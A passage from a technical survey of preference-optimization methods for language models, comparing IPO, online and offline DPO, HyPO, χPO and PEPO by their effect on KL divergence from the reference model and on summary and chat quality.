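IPO is safer here, and its ideal policy shows why:

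$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $P(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the win rate of $y$ against responses from the sampling distribution $\mu$. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so no log-ratio can exceed $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Cycles and concentration

The win rate in IPO's solution depends on the responses it is measured against. When the policy itself generates those responses, each training round changes the target for the next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that this feedback can make the policy oscillate or collapse onto a few responses.

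The oscillation appears in an example where the three responses to a prompt are rock, paper and scissors, the fixed reference is uniform, and IPO is solved exactly in each round at $\beta = 0.1$. If the first samples are 40% rock and 30% each of the others, a direct calculation gives a policy that answers paper 51% of the time. By the fourth round, it answers rock 99% of the time. It then moves to paper, to scissors and back to rock, each time about 1 nat from the reference. The fixed reference limits how far the policy moves but does not make it settle. At $\beta = 1$, the policy returns to the uniform distribution. Smaller updates between samples would also help, which is a reason to sample fresh pairs for every batch rather than train in long rounds.

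Collapse can happen when the labeler ranks responses consistently. Suppose two good responses beat every poor one 99% of the time and one of them beats the other 60% of the time. If 98% of the sampled responses are poor, the win rates of the two good ones differ by only 0.002, and IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ separates their log-ratios by 0.02 nats. Once the policy samples only the two good responses, their win rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and the separation is 1 nat. It stays at 1 nat if the reference is fixed, but grows by another nat each round if the reference is reset every round. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, the ideal policy does not depend on the sampling distribution as long as that distribution covers every response. The paper finds similar oscillation and collapse for DPO once the policy is also used to produce later references and data.

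### Quality at equal KL

We need measurements of both quality and KL to tell whether online training keeps the policy closer to its start or only achieves higher quality at the same distance. Tang and colleagues made the most careful ones, although for IPO instead of DPO. Their four datasets were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

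An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabeled each dataset in place of human raters. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online method first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label the policy's own samples. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information, unlike the methods Guo and colleagues compared. The golden model also judged each policy's quality by its win rate against a strong fixed policy.

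They estimated reverse KL to the SFT model on 256 training prompts with the next-token estimator that Amini and colleagues later recommended. The paper prints the ratio inside the KL the wrong way round, but the estimator is correct. The offline curves pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online method used a single setting. This difference should favor the offline method.

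Tang and colleagues found that online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The differences were larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Quality rose and then fell with KL for both methods, so online sampling did not prevent overoptimization. Because the comparison was made at a given KL, it doesn't show that an online run ends closer to its starting model.

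Another of their measurements does suggest that online training leads to a smaller forward KL from the SFT model. The SFT model was trained on both responses in every pair, so the stored responses roughly resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on the winning responses is therefore close to minus the forward KL, to within about 0.7 nats. This average fell during training for every method, but by far the most for offline training. If the approximation holds, online policies remained more likely than offline ones to produce the SFT model's typical responses, though their reverse KL could still be high.

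### Why the order of the data matters

Online data might help simply because they cover more kinds of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained the offline method on all the pairs from an online run, in random order. Coverage and labels were identical to the online run's, but on most datasets the quality-KL curve was hardly better than with the original data. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result.

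The correction mechanism is a plausible explanation. A pair that rejects a bad habit is useful while the policy has that habit. In shuffled data, many such pairs arrive before the policy has developed the habit or long after it has lost it. Running the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, since the policy then trains on the same data at the same points.

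Tang and colleagues also tried offline training on better responses, using the final online policy to generate both responses in each pair, but this improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. Training seems to work better when the data resemble what the policy generates at that point, which for an offline run means the SFT model's output.

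Even a small share of on-policy data may raise benchmark scores. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, replacing 10% of the data with pairs that included on-policy rejected responses raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. With lower-quality chosen responses, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% did no better in either case.

### Samples or labels

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers have given on-policy sampling too much credit for iterative DPO's gains. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, with labels from a reward model based on Mistral-7B. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. But iterative DPO also trains a separate preference model, which predicted preferences between generated responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, even though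 both started from the same SFT checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an offline method, DP3O, which fits the separate preference model and then trains the policy on its predicted probabilities instead of on hard labels. They report that it performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less training time. In principle, the predicted probabilities also help limit divergence, because a predicted preference of 0.9 gives DPO a finite target margin, unlike a hard label. But DP3O still trains on stored pairs, and its loss constrains the total probability of those responses no more than DPO's does.

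The shuffled-data experiment counts against the strongest version of this argument. A separate preference model labeled those pairs, yet offline training on them still did worse than online training on three of the four datasets. Tang and colleagues used IPO and hard labels, so both results can be right. A better labeler may explain much of the gap in benchmark quality, but only samples from the current policy can reveal new drift.

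### Exploring on purpose

The SFT term in RPO is a precaution for offline training. When training is online, the labeler can check unfamiliar responses, so sampling them becomes useful. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), an online variant of DPO, therefore reverses the sign of the SFT term, which lowers the likelihood of its target responses. If those targets come from the reference, the reversed term rewards a larger forward KL. The policy then depends on the DPO loss to pull it back, which can happen only where the labeler rejects the responses it samples.

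## Penalizing the divergence directly

Training on fresh preference pairs restores the reverse-KL penalty only approximately, and a person or a model has to label every pair. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), the method that Song and colleagues proposed, adds the penalty to the DPO loss directly and estimates it on unlabeled responses from the current policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

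(*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) describes a different method with the same name, which combines stored preferences with online exploration.)

### How HyPO estimates the penalty

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of stored preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Let the current policy write new responses to prompts from the dataset.
3. Compute the log-ratio of each new response and use it to estimate the gradient of the KL.
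4. Update the policy on both terms.

The third part needs some care. Simply differentiating the average log-ratio of the sampled responses does not work. The reference has no trainable parameters, so the gradient of a log-ratio is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The KL changes because new parameters make the policy sample different responses, and its gradient is

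$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Song and colleagues obtain this by multiplying $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by the log-ratio and treating the log-ratio as a constant during differentiation (stop-gradient).

In their experiments, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each response's log-ratio serves as a baseline for the other's to reduce noise. If the log-ratios are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the penalty moves the parameters along

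$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\rho_1 - \rho_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

This looks like a DPO step in which the response with the lower log-ratio always wins, so the penalty, unlike a labeler, can never favor drift. Its weight also grows with the gap between the log-ratios, while DPO's weight never exceeds $\beta$. But drift shared by both responses still cancels, as in online DPO.

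### A penalty is not a limit

Song and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to minimize the DPO loss subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

RLHF satisfies this bound when its learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Song and colleagues prove that the constrained version, like RLHF, needs only local coverage. In principle, a developer could enforce the constraint by discarding every policy that violates it before training, but nobody can list the policies a neural network can represent. They therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. The right penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on $R'$, which they do not know, so they tune $\lambda$.

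A fixed weight gives only a loose guarantee. The reference itself has a DPO loss of $\log 2$ and a KL of zero, so any policy with a lower combined loss must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\log 2}{\lambda}.$$

Song and colleagues used a weight of $\lambda = 0.0001$ for summarization. If both terms are averages over examples, the guaranteed limit on the divergence is about 6,900 nats. Guaranteeing a limit of 27 nats would require a weight about 260 times larger.

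To enforce a chosen limit $K$, a developer could adjust the weight after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} - K)\big).$$

The weight then keeps rising while the estimated KL exceeds the target. The policy can still overshoot the target before the weight is large enough to prevent it, so a strict limit would also require rejecting any checkpoint whose KL is above $K$. The estimate is also noisy because it uses only two responses to each of 64 prompts. Even a perfect controller would limit only the average KL over prompts.

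### A small penalty picks the nearest solution

In the three-response example, the DPO loss is at its minimum for any policy that never produces b and sometimes produces a. The reference gives a and c a combined probability of 0.55, and for any policy without b,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid \text{not } b)\big) + \log\frac{1}{0.55}.$$

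The first term is zero only when the policy keeps a and c in their original ratio. As the penalty weight shrinks toward zero, HyPO's solution therefore approaches (0.82, 0, 0.18), the DPO solution nearest to the reference, with a divergence of 0.60 nats. No value of $\beta$ makes plain DPO select this solution.

At $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the result is almost the same, with the probability of b at about four in a million. At $\lambda = 1$, the policy is roughly (0.71, 0.17, 0.12), which is 0.18 nats from the reference. A small weight is enough to select among solutions with the same DPO loss, while a large one also weakens the fit to the preference.

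For long responses, the policy closest to the reference that minimizes the DPO loss would be useless. A completely flexible policy could minimize the loss just by setting the probability of the dataset's rejected responses to zero, and that probability is almost zero to begin with. Real networks move much further from the reference because their parameters affect many responses at once, which is also how they learn anything from the pairs.

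### Lower KL on summaries

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one epoch on the TL;DR preference pairs, starting from models fine-tuned on human summaries. They estimated reverse KL on the whole validation set of about 6,450 posts, compared with 256 prompts in other studies. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

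| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.17 (2.5) | 44.90 (1.29) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44 (2.39) | 27.07 (2.34) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.39 (0.4) | 68.95 (3.08) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50 (1.89) | 48.98 (4.23) |

KL fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, well beyond the variation between seeds. The win rates also rose, though the gain for the smaller model was only about twice its standard error. The drop in KL is direct evidence that HyPO keeps a language model closer to its starting point than DPO does at the same $\beta$.

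The remaining divergence of 27 nats is still large. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this is at least 0.5 nats per token, compared with at least 1.3 for plain DPO's 69 nats. But both totals are within the limit in the constrained problem that motivated the penalty. With a reward range of 4.6 and $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is 92 nats, so plain DPO already satisfied the constraint, and the penalty reduced the divergence further.

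HyPO and DPO were both trained with $\beta = 0.05$, and the comparison does not include DPO with a larger $\beta$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality on this dataset rises and then falls as KL increases. If DPO at 0.05 was past its peak, a larger $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint might also have lowered KL and raised the win rate. It is therefore unknown how much advantage, if any, HyPO has over DPO at equal KL.

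Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs and tracked reverse KL on 300 validation posts. HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO over this longer run, so the difference is not just due to stopping after one epoch. They plotted these results but gave no exact values.

HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the value network that RLHF usually trains, but generating responses makes it slower than DPO. On four GPUs, the summarization runs took four to five hours with HyPO and one to two with DPO. Song and colleagues note that PPO, the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, still had higher win rates in earlier work.

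### The Llama 3 experiment

For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The last column shows the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.10 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 65.07 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 65.34 |
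| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 65.51 |

DPO lowered the MT-Bench score, while HyPO left it almost unchanged. However, HyPO also had a length penalty here, which added 0.02 to a response's log-ratio for every token, so a 300-token response was penalized as if it had diverged by an extra 6 nats. Some of HyPO's advantage over DPO may come from this length penalty, and there are no KL figures for these models. One epoch of HyPO took 18 hours, six times as long as DPO.

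### How a modest KL hides a huge ratio

Even an exact limit on KL allows extreme behavior on rare responses, because a response that the policy produces 1% of the time contributes only 1% of its log-ratio to the KL. Suppose a policy samples from the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes one string whose probability under the reference is $e^{-100}$. Its reverse KL is 0.94 nats, yet it writes that string about $e^{95}$ times as often as the reference.

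Song and colleagues acknowledge that when the KL is at most $\varepsilon$, the ratio for a response $y$ can be as large as about $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y \mid x)}$. Their guarantee for RLHF therefore assumes separately that the ratios are reasonably small, and they conjecture that KL alone is too weak to remove this assumption.

Large ratios matter because they are where a reward learned from reference samples is least reliable. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $e$ for the error in the learned reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

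$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

A small error on reference samples therefore stays small on the policy's samples if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z^2]$ is small. This quantity equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]$, the average ratio over the policy's responses. Huang and colleagues call it the policy's coverage coefficient, $C^\pi$. It is about $10^{39}$ in the example with the rare string.

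The same quantity limits attempts to estimate the KL without generating new responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that DPO and IPO both handle the KL penalty incorrectly, and adds a KL term computed from off-policy data. In general, importance sampling estimates reverse KL from stored reference responses by weighting each log-ratio by $z$. The estimate is reliable only when these weights are moderate. A stored sample would almost never contain the rare string above, so the estimate would miss its contribution.

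### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build the coverage coefficient into the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \frac{C^\pi - 1}{2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's over the policy's responses, while reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The two are nearly equal for policies close to the reference, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also notes, but the difference between them grows quickly as the ratios increase.

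The method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), starts from the RLHF objective with a penalty of $\beta D_{\chi^2} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels as in DPO, leaving the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big).$$

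Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Clipping keeps the margin between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, so widening the margin past that point brings no further benefit. The method needs no new sampling, and its only changes from DPO are the clipping and the added $z$ in what Huang and colleagues call the link function. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty could push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer applies.

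The change greatly reduces how far the ideal policy can move. Ratios average to one over the reference, so the response with the lowest reward has a ratio of at most one and $\phi$ of at most one. If rewards span a range $R$, no other response can have a $\phi$ more than $R/\beta$ higher, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{R}{\beta}\right).$$

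Huang and colleagues state the first bound up to constants. With $R = 4.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than 47 times as likely as under the reference, and the KL is at most 3.9 nats. Under the KL penalty alone, the KL limit is 46 nats, and a response can become up to about $10^{20}$ times as likely.

Such a tight limit also rules out harmless changes. If the starting model opens one response in 22,000 with a certain polite phrase, a policy that always uses the phrase must make some response at least 22,000 times as likely. Neither divergence distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones, but the chi-squared divergence penalizes this change far more.

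### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy $\pi$ that the reference covers well. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, its shortfall in true reward is, with high probability, at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $V_{\max}$ bounds the gap in implicit reward between any two responses. Only the comparison policy's coverage appears, as in the theorem behind RPO, but this result does not require a convex class of reward models.

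Their example with four responses, in which DPO with an SFT term could fail, shows the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties. With the wrong reward model, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the policy with a KL penalty almost always gives the worthless response $a_2$. A direct calculation shows that the policy with a chi-squared penalty gives it only about 0.5% of the time. That policy chooses the safe response $a_0$ more than 99% of the time, earns an average reward of 0.50 and is 0.69 nats from the reference. The chi-squared penalty limits the effect of the wrong rewards because it keeps the policy from greatly raising a rare response's probability.

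For language models, however, the exponential factor makes the bound uninformative, as with RPO, given a reward range of 4.6 and a dataset of realistic size. Huang and colleagues say the factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier work. The coverage coefficient can also be very large. A policy that keeps only the best 1% of the reference's responses has a coefficient of 100, but by Jensen's inequality, any policy's coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For a policy 27 nats from the reference, like the smaller HyPO model, that is more than 500 billion.

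### The loss still covers only stored pairs

The limit on ratios applies to the ideal policy, but χPO, like DPO, trains on a fixed set of pairs and may not reach that policy. In the three-response example, the loss contains the probabilities of a and b but not that of c. A policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on c and still minimize the loss, provided b is sufficiently unlikely relative to a.

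The theorem excludes such policies by assuming that the bound $V_{\max}$ holds for every pair of possible responses. At $\beta = 1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, this assumption would keep c below about 0.14 in the example. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because a class of bounded reward models produces policies that satisfy it. They also suggest controlling the bound by clipping, but the clipping in the loss applies only to the stored pairs and does not restrict a neural network's probabilities elsewhere.

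On those pairs, the new link function has a strong effect only when a response's probability rises above its reference value. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO needs a margin of 56 nats to reach a loss of 0.06. χPO reaches the same loss when the chosen response's log-probability rises by 4 nats and the rejected response's stays fixed. If only the rejected response's log-probability changes, it has to fall by 55 nats, almost as far as under DPO. When both responses are well below their reference probabilities, $z$ is close to zero, $\phi(z)$ is practically $\log z$, and the two losses are nearly the same. χPO therefore makes it less likely that both responses will collapse, but does no more than DPO to reverse the collapse once it has happened.

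### Summaries again, with more training

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
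| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of one epoch and $\beta = 0.05$, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO better tolerates longer training and a much smaller $\beta$, although its win rate also dropped after four epochs at $\beta = 0.05$.

They also plotted reverse KL over two epochs, averaged over two seeds, and found it significantly lower for χPO at the same $\beta$. They do not give the values in the text, so the reduction is hard to compare with HyPO's. Comparing divergence at equal $\beta$ also favors χPO, because its objective adds a chi-squared penalty of the same weight to DPO's full KL penalty. As with HyPO, a fair test would need DPO at larger values of $\beta$. The two methods' best win rates in the table are nearly equal, which suggests that careful tuning of DPO could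 close much of the gap in quality.

### When the pairs come from other models

Later work keeps the idea of caution but implements it differently. *SquareχPO* (2025) develops a differentially private and robust version of χPO. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that χPO's guarantee assumes the pairs are samples from the reference. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot compute. This mismatch weakens the guarantee about reward, because an error that is small on GPT-4's responses may not be small on the reference's. The limit on the ideal policy's ratios still holds wherever the pairs came from.

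Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small DPO-style adapter on each. It takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives each response, after correcting for each policy's average log-ratio on the others' data, and then rescales these values to sum to one. If one policy gives a strange response a probability of 10% and another gives it one in a million, the response stays rare. This removes drift that differs between the policies but not drift they all share, and they may share a good deal because they start from the same model and minimize nearly the same loss.

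Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee under single-policy coverage for tabular policies, in which every response has its own free parameter. They report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well for one with 34 billion. Exact sampling draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it takes longer the more the policies disagree. Even modest disagreement per token can make acceptance very rare for long responses. The paper also offers an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.
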